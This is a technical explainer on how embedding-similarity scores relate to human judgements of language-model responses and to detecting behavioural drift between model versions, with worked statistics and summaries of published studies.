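# Do embedding-similarity scores agree with human judgements of AI responses, and do they detect behavioural drift before people do?

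## What similarity scores measure, what raters judge and what counts as drift

An embedding-similarity score measures how close two texts are in content. A trained model turns each text into a list of numbers, and a short formula compares the two lists to produce the score. People who build and run AI systems use these scores to grade a language model's response by its closeness to a reference, such as an expert's answer to the same question. They also use them to watch for change, by comparing a model's current responses with earlier ones and treating a fall in similarity as a warning. Neither use needs a human reader, so both are cheap. But both assume that the score falls when a careful reader would object to the difference between two texts and stays high otherwise, and only human readers can check that assumption.

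That assumption is hard to test, partly because papers in the field use "alignment" and "drift" to mean several things. A score may do well on one of them and badly on another.

### From text to number

An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model, called an encoder, assigns to a text so that texts used in similar ways get similar lists. One popular encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2, gives every text 768 numbers, whether it is a single word or a paragraph.

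An encoder built on a language model such as BERT produces one vector (a list of numbers) for each token, meaning a word or a piece of a word. A pooling step merges these, usually by averaging, into one vector for the whole text, called its embedding. Pooling alone gives poor results. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) averaged BERT's token vectors without further training and compared the resulting similarities with human ratings on seven datasets. The average rank correlation was 0.55, below the 0.61 they got from averaging older word vectors that ignore context. When they trained the network further on about a million sentence pairs labelled as contradiction, entailment or neutral, the correlation rose to 0.75. Closeness between embeddings therefore reflects what the training data treated as close.

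Cosine similarity is the usual way to compare two embeddings *u* and *v*. It is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

Suppose a reference has the embedding (1, 2, 2) and a response has the embedding (2, 1, 2). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. Each vector has length √9 = 3, so the cosine is 8 / (3 × 3), or about 0.89. Doubling the response's embedding to (4, 2, 4) doubles both the sum and the vector's length, so the cosine stays the same. *From Frequency to Meaning* (2010), a survey of vector methods, explains that the cosine depends only on the angle between the vectors. A text with the embedding (2, −2, 1) is at a right angle to the reference and scores 0. Vectors that point in opposite directions score −1.

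Cosines between real embeddings rarely fall in the lower part of that range. Even words with little in common score well above zero. *SemScore* (2024), a tutorial on the Hugging Face site, gives these values for single words under all-mpnet-base-v2: 0.534 for lemon and orange, 0.291 for lemon and car, and 0.341 for car and money. Contradiction doesn't push the cosine towards −1 either. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two nearly identical sentences still had a cosine of 0.98 after one was negated.

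### One vector per text, or one per token

The simplest way to score a response is to embed it and a reference answer, then take the cosine similarity of the two vectors. Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024) proposed this in *SEMSCORE* for instruction-following models, with all-mpnet-base-v2 as the encoder. The method is fast and easy to reproduce, but one vector has to represent the whole response, so a wrong date in a long answer changes it very little.

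BERTScore keeps one vector per token instead. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, designed it because older metrics count shared words and so miss paraphrases. Given the reference "people like foreign cars", two standard word-overlap metrics prefer "people like visiting places abroad" to "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore pairs each token with the most similar token on the other side, using vectors that depend on the surrounding sentence. Let the reference have *m* tokens with the vectors *r*₁ to *r*ₘ, and the response *n* tokens with the vectors *c*₁ to *c*ₙ. Then:

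$$R=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{j}\,\cos(r_i,c_j) \qquad P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_{i}\,\cos(r_i,c_j) \qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Recall (*R*) is the average best-match score of the reference's tokens against the response, and precision (*P*) is the same average for the response's tokens against the reference. For example, if a reference has three tokens whose best matches score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and a response has two tokens whose best matches score 0.9 and 0.8, then recall is 2.3/3 = 0.77, precision is 1.7/2 = 0.85, and F1, which combines them, is 0.81. Recall is lower because the response has no good counterpart for the third reference token. An answer padded with unsupported material would have lower precision than recall. Looking at *P* and *R* separately is therefore more useful than F1 for checking whether a model omits things or invents them.

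Zhang and colleagues add two refinements. The first gives rare words more weight than common ones, using inverse document frequency, which is the negative logarithm of the share of reference sentences that contain the word. The second spreads out the raw scores, which fall in a narrow band. They paired a million random sentences from web text, took the average score *b* of these unrelated pairs, and rescaled every result as (score − *b*)/(1 − *b*). If *b* were 0.85, a raw 0.92 would become 0.47. Rescaling keeps the ranking of responses the same but makes it easier to see how far a score is above chance.

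### Choices that change the number

The choice of encoder matters most. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compared cosines from six widely used encoders with human similarity ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, for the same 1,379 sentence pairs. People rated 24.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or higher. For each encoder, the table gives the rank correlation with the human ratings (1 would mean an identical order), the share of pairs with a cosine of at least 0.8, and the share of those pairs that people also rated at least 0.8.

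| Encoder | Rank correlation with ratings | Pairs with cosine ≥ 0.8 | Accepted pairs that people rate ≥ 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.813 | 17.5% | 73.4% |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.819 | 26.9% | 63.9% |
| paraphrase-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.861 | 26.1% | 67.2% |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 0.859 | 41.8% | 52.3% |
| e5-base-v2 | 0.864 | 82.6% | 29.6% |
| gte-base | 0.854 | 84.5% | 29.0% |

The six encoders rank the pairs about equally well but give very different similarity values. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 under one encoder and 0.189 under another. The encoder e5-base-v2 has the best rank correlation, but its scale is among the hardest to interpret.

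This happens because trained encoders place their vectors in a narrow cone, whose width depends on training settings that have nothing to do with meaning. If embeddings spread evenly in all directions, unrelated texts would score close to 0. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, proved for a class of simple linear models that regularisation, a penalty that training places on large parameters, can make the cosines arbitrary. They warn that deep models may have the same problem. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, measured the effect on Reddit comments. Random pairs averaged 0.111 under all-mpnet-base-v2, 0.520 under a BGE encoder, and 0.924 under DeBERTa, a language model not trained for sentence similarity. On that corpus, a score of 0.82 is far above the average for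 random pairs under all-mpnet-base-v2 but below it under DeBERTa.

Commercial encoders differ in the same way. *Using LLM-Generated Draft Replies to Support Human Experts* (Bach, Babic and colleagues, 2024) compared 2,306 machine-written drafts with the replies sent by staff at DNV, a Norwegian ship-classification company. With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, most cosines fell between 0.65 and 1. With its successor, text-embedding-3-large, cosines for the same pairs covered nearly the whole range from 0 to 1, with a median of 0.53. A cut-off of 0.6 would have passed almost every draft under the older encoder and fewer than half under the newer one. A team that upgrades its encoder but keeps its threshold therefore, in effect, changes its standard unintentionally.

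Two encoders can rank pairs in a similar order but differ in how many they score above a threshold. *G-IdiomAlign* (2026), a benchmark of idioms with matching meanings in different languages, scored 18,785 pairs with two encoders. The scores correlated at 0.807, but the same threshold kept very different numbers of pairs.

Tacheny's remedy is calibration: for each encoder, fit a rising curve that converts its cosines into the human scale. The simplest curve he tried is a sigmoid,

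$$g(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

where *s* is the cosine and the constants *a* and *b* come from a fit to 5,749 rated pairs. After calibration, people agreed with 79% to 86% of the pairs that passed a threshold of 0.8, whichever encoder Tacheny used. Because the curve only rises, it cannot reverse the order of two pairs. That is also its limit. Any two of the six encoders put between 8.0% and 14.8% of comparisons in opposite order, and no rescaling can settle which of them is right.

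The calibrated scale also depends on the ratings used to fit it. When Tacheny applied his curves to two datasets whose raters had judged how *related* two sentences were, the calibrated values were too low. For three of the six encoders, they were further from the human ratings than the raw cosines were. He suspects the rating instructions caused this, though the sentences differed as well. Nearly all the texts in his main test were single sentences, whereas a chatbot's answer may run to several paragraphs. A team grading AI responses would therefore need to calibrate on its own responses, rated by its own raters.

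The choice of reference deserves more attention than it gets. Aynetdinov and Akbik ask for a reference that a person has written or at least checked. Bach and colleagues used the reply that the expert sent, which is realistic, but the expert could see the draft and copy from it, so the two texts were not independent. The Hugging Face tutorial used GPT-4's answers as references, on the assumption that GPT-4 answers best, so its scores measure resemblance to GPT-4, including its errors. In drift monitoring, the reference is often the model's own earlier response. A high score then means that little has changed, but doesn't show whether the earlier response was good.

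Long texts raise their own problems. Some pipelines cut a text off after a fixed number of tokens (256 in Liu and Shu's DeBERTa set-up), so the rest doesn't affect the score. Others embed each sentence separately and average the results, as Tacheny did for the few texts with more than one sentence. Length itself can also change the cosine. Liu and Shu took 20,000 comments of at least 150 words and cut each to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. Between the 10-word and 150-word versions, the average cosine between comments rose from 0.904 to 0.968 under DeBERTa and from 0.452 to 0.612 under BGE. Under all-mpnet-base-v2 it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with no steady trend. BGE's scores changed the most even though it was trained for sentence similarity, so such training doesn't guarantee that length won't affect the score.

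The effect had already misled Liu, one of the two researchers, in an earlier study. That study found that conservative commenters on one forum grew more alike after late 2022, while liberal commenters on another changed far less. When the pair replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, 81% of the difference remained.

*Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) disputes that length itself causes the crowding of long texts, and attributes it to pooling combined with changes of meaning within the text. The two accounts are compatible, because the first 150 words of a comment usually contain more changes of meaning than the first ten. On either account, if a model starts to give shorter answers, a monitor's similarity score may change even though the substance of the answers has not.

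### Three questions for raters

Human judgement, the standard for all of these scores, also needs a definition. A rater may have to decide whether two texts mean the same thing, whether a response is faithful to a reference, or whether a response does what an instruction or policy requires.

An example in *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business AI systems, helps to tell these apart. A travel assistant is told to recommend non-stop flights first. The reference answer lists a non-stop flight and then two connections, and a new response lists the same three flights with the non-stop one last. A rater who compares meaning would find the texts almost equivalent. A rater who checks fidelity would find every flight present and might deduct a little for the order. A rater who checks the instruction would fail the response. If the assistant were asked about another date and listed entirely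 different flights with the non-stop one first, its response would comply fully but bear little resemblance to the reference.

Researchers train and test encoders mostly on data about whether two texts mean the same thing. In the STS Benchmark, the source of Tacheny's main ratings, people score sentence pairs from 0 to 5. Reimers and Gurevych also tested encoders on a different definition of similarity, using pairs of arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty that counted as similar only if they made similar claims *and* gave similar reasons. InferSent, an older encoder, reached a rank correlation with the ratings of 0.68 on the STS Benchmark and 0.27 on the arguments. The smaller version of Sentence-BERT, fine-tuned on two of the topics and tested on the third, reached 0.51 on the arguments, compared with 0.85 for the same design on the benchmark.

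Response fidelity is a human rater's judgement of how far a response preserves the content of its reference. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), raters compared answers from leading models with references that at least two domain experts had validated. Unlike sameness of meaning, fidelity depends on which text is the reference. A response can add a harmless explanation and remain faithful, but leaving out a warning from the reference could be serious. Cosine similarity is the same whichever text is the reference, so it cannot distinguish an addition from an omission.

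Substantive compliance is whether the response does what the instruction or policy requires, whatever its wording. Raters can judge it from the rule alone, without a reference answer. The raters in Aynetdinov and Akbik's study were closer to this question than to the other two, since they graded the quality of responses to instructions from A to D. A high correlation between cosine similarity and such grades would show that good responses tended to resemble the expert's answer, but not whether a particular response broke a rule.

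Authors use "alignment" to mean different things. In *G-IdiomAlign*, aligned idioms are idioms that mean the same. Bach and colleagues report "moderate alignment" between drafts and sent replies, meaning closeness to a reference. *AI Assurance* lists "alignment adjustments" among the changes a provider may make to a model, where the term concerns how the model behaves. Tacheny uses the index term "human alignment" for the agreement between a score and its raters. Readers therefore can't assess a claim that an embedding score "measures alignment" until its author says which question the raters answered.

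### Three meanings of drift

The meaning of "drift" also varies between papers. In *Response drift across frontier large language models*, it means deviation from an expert's reference at one moment. This doesn't require any change over time, so a model can show a great deal of drift on the day of its release. *Combating Instruction Conflict via Energy-Driven Latent Conflict Detection* (2026) also uses the phrase "response drift", but for a response that departs from the rules the model's operator has set.

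Drift between model versions is a change over time in how a model responds to comparable inputs. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) calls it behavioural drift when a provider updates a model without changing the address that customers' software uses to reach it, and the update breaks something the customers relied on. According to *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), providers announce such changes, if at all, in documentation that they can edit at any time. To measure this drift, a customer needs a baseline of responses collected while the behaviour was acceptable.

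A fixed reference cannot replace the baseline, because two very different answers can be equally similar to the reference. Suppose the expert's answer has the embedding (0, 1), the old model's answer (3, 4) and the new model's answer (−3, 4). Both models' answers have a cosine similarity of 4/5 = 0.8 to the expert's, but their similarity to each other is only (−9 + 16)/25 = 0.28. A dashboard that tracks similarity to the expert's answer would miss this large change.

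The third meaning of drift is change within a long conversation. *SPASM* (2026), a method for simulating dialogues between assigned characters, defines it as 1 − cos(*u*, *v*), where *u* is the embedding of a starting answer and *v* is the embedding of the answer at a later turn. The result ranges from 0 to 2. *SAHOO* (2026), which monitors systems that revise themselves over repeated cycles, halves this quantity so that it ranges from 0 to 1. A cosine of 0.82 is a drift of 0.18 in *SPASM* but 0.09 in *SAHOO*, so drift figures from two papers can't be compared without checking the formulas. The conversational measure also needs comparable questions, because the answers ought to differ if the user has moved from visas to restaurants.

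Under any definition of drift, a measured change has to exceed the variation of an unchanged model. Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, and *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) calls this ordinary variation "drift". In a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions from March and June 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported that answers from the same version differed in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats these figures as the closest published counterpart of its own null test, which compares two samples from one unchanged model and should find no drift.

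Lead time is the time between a monitor's first valid alarm and when people notice the same change. In the hypothetical travel-assistant example, the assistant starts ignoring the rule about non-stop flights after an unannounced update, user satisfaction dips, and the problem lasts for weeks before anyone identifies it. A monitor that caught the broken rule on the second day would have a lead time of weeks. If it raised an alarm that day because the answers had become shorter, it would have no lead time, because it would have detected a different change.

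## How to test a score against human ratings

To find out whether an embedding score can replace a careful reader, a team compares the score with human ratings of the same responses in six steps. The team chooses the judgement that the score should predict, samples responses that include failures, collects several ratings of each response, measures how far the raters agree with one another, computes the correlation between scores and ratings, and repeats the test on data it did not use to choose the score. A mistake at any step can make a poor score correlate strongly with the ratings or a good score correlate weakly.

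### The judgement and the sample

Raters should judge the same quality that the score will be used to measure. A team that wants to release or block support answers needs ratings of substantive compliance, and a team that checks rewrites needs ratings of fidelity. What raters are asked to judge can change the sign of the correlation. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) compared automatic metrics with several kinds of human judgement of news summaries. The metrics generally did better when the human evaluation was based on a reference summary, and some correlated negatively with ratings that people gave without one. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review, describes two older studies with opposite results. In one, metrics predicted whether a text had the right content better than whether it read well, and in the other they did the reverse.

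A random sample from a competent model contains few failures, so a team should seek them out. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) recommends testing metrics on texts with significant errors, such as deliberately corrupted human-written summaries. For a support assistant, a team could take correct answers and delete a warning, reverse a condition or change a date, then add real failures from its logs. The test set should also include correct answers worded very differently from the reference.

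Deliberate errors are often cruder than real ones, and adding too many makes the test too easy. If half the sample is nonsense, almost any score will correlate well with the ratings. A study should therefore report results for both an ordinary sample of responses and the one with added errors.

### Several ratings per response

A single rating mixes the quality of the response with one person's mood, strictness and slips. With several ratings, a team can average out some of this and measure how much of it there is. A common measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha:

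$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here *D*ₒ is the disagreement among raters of the same response, and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if the same ratings were assigned to responses at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

Agreement between raters depends heavily on the question they are asked. In *Towards Better Evaluation of Instruction-Following* (2023), Skopek, Aralikatte and colleagues collected 900 model answers to instructions about short documents, and at least three people rated each answer. Alpha was 0.54 when raters judged whether the answer followed the instruction, but only 0.11 when they rated how well it did so from 1 to 5. A team that gets an alpha like 0.11 should rewrite its guidelines or ask a coarser question before computing any correlation.

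Disagreement among raters can also make an automatic measure look better than it is. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, had a language model label sentence pairs that five people had each labelled as entailment, neutral or contradiction. Alpha between the model's labels and the majority human label was 0.72, slightly above the 0.70 among the people themselves. On the 58% of pairs where all five people agreed, the model reached 0.83, while the human figure was 1.00 by definition. The contested pairs had lowered the overall human figure. The comparison also favours the model because the majority view of five people is a steadier target than the view of one. In the researchers' simulation, when many items were contested, even random labels could appear to agree with people better than people agreed with each other. A claim that a score agrees with people "as well as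 people agree with each other" should therefore come with a separate figure for the responses on which the raters agreed.

### Pearson, Spearman, Kendall and r squared

A correlation coefficient describes how far two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship of the kind it measures. Pearson's *r* measures how close the points lie to a straight line. For *n* responses with scores *x*ᵢ and average ratings *y*ᵢ:

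$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2\;\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

Spearman's ρ applies the same formula to ranks instead of the numbers themselves. Kendall's τ looks at every pair of responses and counts the pairs that score and rating put in the same order (*C*) and in opposite order (*D*). When there are no ties, with *d*ᵢ as the difference between a response's two ranks:

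$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} \qquad \tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

If five responses have ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and scores of 0.60, 0.70, 0.68, 0.72 and 0.95, only the second and third scores are out of order. Spearman's ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.90. Nine of the ten pairs of responses are in the same order by score as by rating, and one isn't, so Kendall's τ is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.80. Pearson's *r* is 0.87, because the last score lies well above the line through the others. The three coefficients have different scales, so a τ of 0.80 in one paper doesn't necessarily show weaker agreement than a ρ of 0.90 in another.

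Tacheny's calibration curves change Pearson's *r* but not Spearman's ρ or Kendall's τ, which depend only on order, and order is what matters for ranking responses. If 100 responses are rated on a five-point scale, many will tie, and most studies then use τ-b, a version of Kendall's coefficient that adjusts for ties. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, combined three coefficients with four ways of grouping the data. On a standard set of summaries, no two of the 12 combinations ranked 32 automatic metrics identically, so a team should choose its coefficient and grouping before it sees the results.

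The square of Pearson's *r* is the share of the variation in ratings that a straight-line fit to the scores accounts for. McGinness, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024), in *Highlighting Case Studies in LLM Literature Review of Interdisciplinary System Science*, compared embedding similarity with experts' verdicts on answers that language models had extracted from research papers. They reported correlations from 0.48 to 0.77, which correspond to 23% and 59% of the variation, and concluded that the similarity was a valid metric. At *r* = 0.48, the typical error in predicting a verdict is only 12% smaller than the error from guessing the average every time. Their table also shows that tasks with similar average scores can receive very different verdicts. On one task, GPT-4's answers had an average similarity of 0.81 to the expert's, and the expert judged 10% of them correct. On another, the average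 similarity was 0.84 and all of them were correct.

Every correlation also needs a confidence interval. An *r* of 0.50 has a 95% interval of about 0.26 to 0.68 with 50 independent responses, and about 0.39 to 0.60 with 200. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) found wide intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the data with replacement and recomputing the correlation each time. Responses to the same prompt aren't independent, so the bootstrap should draw whole prompts, with all their responses.

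### One response or a whole model

Item-level correlation compares scores with ratings across individual responses. System-level correlation averages the scores and ratings for each model, then compares the averages. Names vary between papers. Gao and colleagues call item-level correlation "global" and use "item level" for a correlation computed within each model and then averaged.

Results can differ greatly between the two levels. In this invented data set, four models each give four responses, and people rate each response from 1 to 10.

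| Model | Rating and score of each response | Mean rating | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 0.60; 1 and 0.80; 7 and 0.60; 7 and 0.80 | 4 | 0.70 |
| B | 2 and 0.61; 2 and 0.81; 8 and 0.61; 8 and 0.81 | 5 | 0.71 |
| C | 3 and 0.63; 3 and 0.83; 9 and 0.63; 9 and 0.83 | 6 | 0.73 |
| D | 4 and 0.64; 4 and 0.84; 10 and 0.64; 10 and 0.84 | 7 | 0.74 |

Across the four averages, Pearson's *r* is 0.07/√(5 × 0.001) = 0.99. Across the 16 responses, it is 0.28/√(164 × 0.164) = 0.05. Within each model, a bad response is as likely as a good one to get a high score. Averaging cancels that noise and leaves the small differences between models, which happen to be in the same order for scores and ratings.

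The averages would support choosing model D over model A, but not filtering individual responses. With a cut-off of 0.75, eight responses pass and eight fail, and both groups have the ratings 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 8, 9 and 10. Using the score to release, block or escalate a single response requires evidence that it agrees with human ratings on individual responses, preferably with counts of the good and bad responses on each side of the cut-off.

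Real metrics show the same gap in a milder form. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) cites results for translation into English in which the correlation between BLEU, a word-overlap metric, and human ratings was above 0.9 at system level but below 0.5 for single segments.

A high system-level correlation can be imprecise because it is usually calculated from few models. The data sets that Gao and colleagues collected cover between 5 and 16 models each. With four models, a correlation of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.70 to nearly 1. In *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (2018), most system-level correlations were not statistically significant, whereas all the sentence-level ones were significant but low.

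System-level correlation also depends on how different the models are. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, measured it using only pairs of systems with the small score differences common in practice. For ROUGE, another word-overlap metric, their best estimate of the correlation with human judgement was near 0. A drift monitor that averages hundreds of responses a day needs something like system-level agreement, but it compares versions of one model, which may differ far less than the rival models in a validation study.

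### Noisy ratings lower the correlation

Even a good score can't correlate strongly with unreliable ratings. Reliability is the share of the variation in a set of measurements that would recur if someone measured again. A textbook formula for attenuation, the weakening of a correlation by random error, relates the correlation that a study observes to the one that it would find with error-free measurements:

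$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\,\sqrt{\text{rel}_{\text{score}}\times\text{rel}_{\text{ratings}}}$$

The correlation between two independent sets of ratings of the same responses estimates the reliability of the ratings. An encoder normally gives the same score for the same two texts, but a response's score can depend on which expert wrote the reference, since two experts may write different references that are equally good. The correlation between scores computed with one expert's references and scores computed with the other's estimates the reliability of the score.

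Suppose the true correlation is 0.70, the reliability of the score is 0.90, and one person rates each response with a reliability of 0.50. The observed correlation will be about 0.70 × √(0.90 × 0.50) = 0.47. Even a score with a true correlation of 1 would reach only 0.67. Averaging three such raters raises the reliability of the ratings to (3 × 0.50)/(1 + 2 × 0.50) = 0.75, which raises the observed correlation to 0.58 without any change to the score.

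Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities recovers the true correlation only if the reliabilities are right. Skopek and colleagues report an alpha of 0.11 for their human ratings. If that were the reliability of a single rating, even a perfect predictor would correlate with the average of three ratings at just over 0.5. Yet their best LLM judge reached about 0.60, which the correction would have raised above 1, an impossible value. The averaged ratings were evidently more reliable than alpha implied. A study should report the observed correlation alongside any corrected one.

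The formula also accounts only for random error. If all the raters prefer long answers, they will agree with one another, and the ratings will look reliable.

### A narrow range leaves nothing to correlate

Correlation depends on how much the responses in the sample differ in quality. If nearly all of them are good, the remaining differences in ratings are mostly noise. Suppose a score and its ratings correlate at *r* in a varied sample, and a new sample is so uniform that the standard deviation of the ratings is only a fraction *u* of what it was. If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter, the new correlation is

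$$r'=\frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}$$

With *r* = 0.70 and *u* = 0.3, the new correlation is 0.28. The score hasn't changed, and neither has its relationship to quality.

Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues (2024), in *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?*, measured this effect on English–German translations. They computed each metric's rank correlation with human ratings among translations of the same source text, then averaged the results. BERTScore's correlation fell from 0.325 on all the translations to 0.134 on source texts whose translations were all free of major errors. The correlation for COMET, a metric trained on human ratings, fell from 0.461 to 0.202. The samples were of equal size, so a lack of data doesn't explain the drop. These results show that the metrics can't reliably rank good translations, but not that they miss serious errors.

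In the extreme case, the human ratings vary too little for a correlation to be useful. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, studied how language models make people's writing styles more alike when they polish a text. The argument depends on the rewrites keeping the original content. The main evidence for that was cosine similarity under OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, with 87% of the cosines above 0.95. As a check, four of the researchers rated 20 random pairs of Reddit stories and their rewrites on a three-point scale, where 3 meant only minor differences in the information. The average rating was 2.97, with a standard deviation of 0.07.

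Those figures fit 78 ratings of 3 and two ratings of 2. The description of the check gives no correlation with cosine similarity, and any correlation would depend on the one or two pairs that received the lower ratings. The check supports only the claim that these rewrites mostly kept their content, as judged by four people from the research team. It can't show that the cosine would have fallen if a rewrite had changed the story, because an encoder that gave every pair 0.96 would also have passed.

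The agreement statistic needs the same caution. The researchers report 0.947 on Gwet's AC1, a measure that stays high when nearly all ratings fall in one category. Assuming the two lower ratings fell on different pairs reproduces that value and gives a Krippendorff's alpha of about −0.01. Alpha is near zero, even though the raters agreed almost completely, because they saw almost no differences in quality between the pairs. A better test of the cosine would have included pairs from across its whole range and rewrites with missing or altered events.

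### Comparing the score with response length

A score may correlate with human ratings because of response length rather than meaning. Raters often favour longer answers because they contain more information, and Liu and Shu showed that length alone can change cosine similarity. Before concluding that an encoder detects quality, a team should check how well word count predicts the ratings on the same data.

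Skopek and colleagues ran this control. For the yes-or-no question, they used the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a response that follows the instruction scores higher than one that doesn't. Guessing gives 50%. Word count gave 42%, so longer answers were somewhat more likely to fail. BARTScore, a metric based on a language model, gave 68%. They conclude that length was among the worst predictors for both questions. But in their results for the 1-to-5 ratings, word count had a correlation of about 0.29 in absolute size, against about 0.25 for BARTScore. Without the word-count comparison, BARTScore's 0.25 might have been taken as a sign of modest skill.

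Combining simple predictors can work even better. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (2022) found that, on one set of dialogues, length and perplexity (a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model) together correlated with human ratings significantly better than the learned metrics did.

Partial correlation shows how much of the agreement remains once length is held constant. With *s* for score, *h* for human rating and *l* for length:

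$$r_{sh\cdot l}=\frac{r_{sh}-r_{sl}\,r_{hl}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{sl}^2)(1-r_{hl}^2)}}$$

If the score correlates at 0.40 with the ratings and 0.60 with length, and the ratings correlate at 0.50 with length, the partial correlation controlling for length is 0.10/0.69 = 0.14. Most of the apparent agreement came from length. Some of that agreement may be legitimate, since a very short answer often leaves something out, but a word count would have caught those cases without an encoder.

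Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) introduced stronger controls for translation research, called sentinel metrics, in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*. These are models trained on human ratings but given too little information to judge a translation properly. One receives only the source text, so it must give every translation of a sentence the same score. In *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025), which reports four measures of agreement with raters, it ranked 25th on three. On the fourth, it had a correlation of 0.262 and ranked 13th, ahead of some metrics that had access to the translation. A source-only score can correlate with ratings only if the calculation combines translations of different source texts, some of which are harder to translate well.

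The same thing can happen with AI responses, because easy questions may produce both high similarity and high ratings. A score that tracks question difficulty will then seem to track answer quality. To guard against this, a team can collect several responses to each prompt and compute the correlation within prompts as well as across them.

### Held-out data

A team that tries ten encoders, three pooling methods and several thresholds on one set of ratings will find a combination that looks good partly by luck. It should make those choices on one part of the data, then report the result on the rest without changing them. It should split the data by prompt, because responses to the same prompt share a reference and often share mistakes.

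Gao and colleagues measured how much a ranking of metrics can depend on which inputs are tested. They randomly split each data set's inputs in half 1,000 times, ranked the 32 metrics on each half, and compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ. The average τ was 0.77 when they ranked metrics by Pearson's *r* across all single responses, but only 0.49 when they used Spearman's ρ at system level. The encoder that best matches human ratings of model averages on one set of prompts may therefore well not be the best on another.

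A random split tests the score only on data like that used to develop it. *Spurious Correlations* reports that metrics that correlated fairly well with human ratings on the data sets released with them did about as well as simple predictors, such as length, on other data sets. If a score will be used on next year's model or a new group of users, the held-out set should include responses from another model and prompts from another source.

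## What studies have found about agreement with human raters

Published correlations between embedding similarity and human ratings range from 0.97 to slightly below zero, but they come from very different tests. The highest comes from comparing the averages of 12 models, two of which had not been trained to follow instructions. The lowest comes from comparing ten leading models' answers to the same questions, and other numbers in that study make it unclear whether the correlation is actually negative.

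### Rankings of whole models

Aynetdinov and Akbik obtained the most favourable result. They tested their cosine score on 252 instructions, ranging from text completion to coding and logic problems, for which human experts had written target answers. Grades for the answers of GPT-3 and seven versions of it trained further to follow instructions came from an earlier study. Aynetdinov and Akbik added GPT-4, GPT-3.5, LLaMA and Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. One expert gave most of the new grades, and a second checked a sample. Aynetdinov and Akbik then converted the grades to numbers, averaged them for each model, and compared those averages with the averages of the cosine score and of eight existing metrics.

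The cosine score had the highest correlation on both coefficients, with a Kendall's τ of 0.879 and a Pearson's *r* of 0.970. BERTScore reached 0.848 and 0.944, and ROUGE-L, which is based on the words two texts share in the same order, reached 0.788 and 0.933. An LLM judge running on a version of GPT-3.5 reached 0.840 and 0.911. These are all system-level correlations, so a team can't use them to judge how far to trust the score of a single response.

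The rankings behind the coefficients show how small the differences are. Self-Instruct, SuperNI and T0 are sets of training data for following instructions.

| Model | Human ratings | Cosine | BERTScore | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-3.5 (gpt-3.5-turbo) | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| text-davinci-003 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| text-davinci-002 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| text-davinci-001 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
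| GPT-3 with Self-Instruct | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Alpaca | 7 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| GPT-3 with Self-Instruct and SuperNI | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-3 with SuperNI | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-3 with T0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-3, no instruction training | 11 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| LLaMA, no instruction training | 12 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

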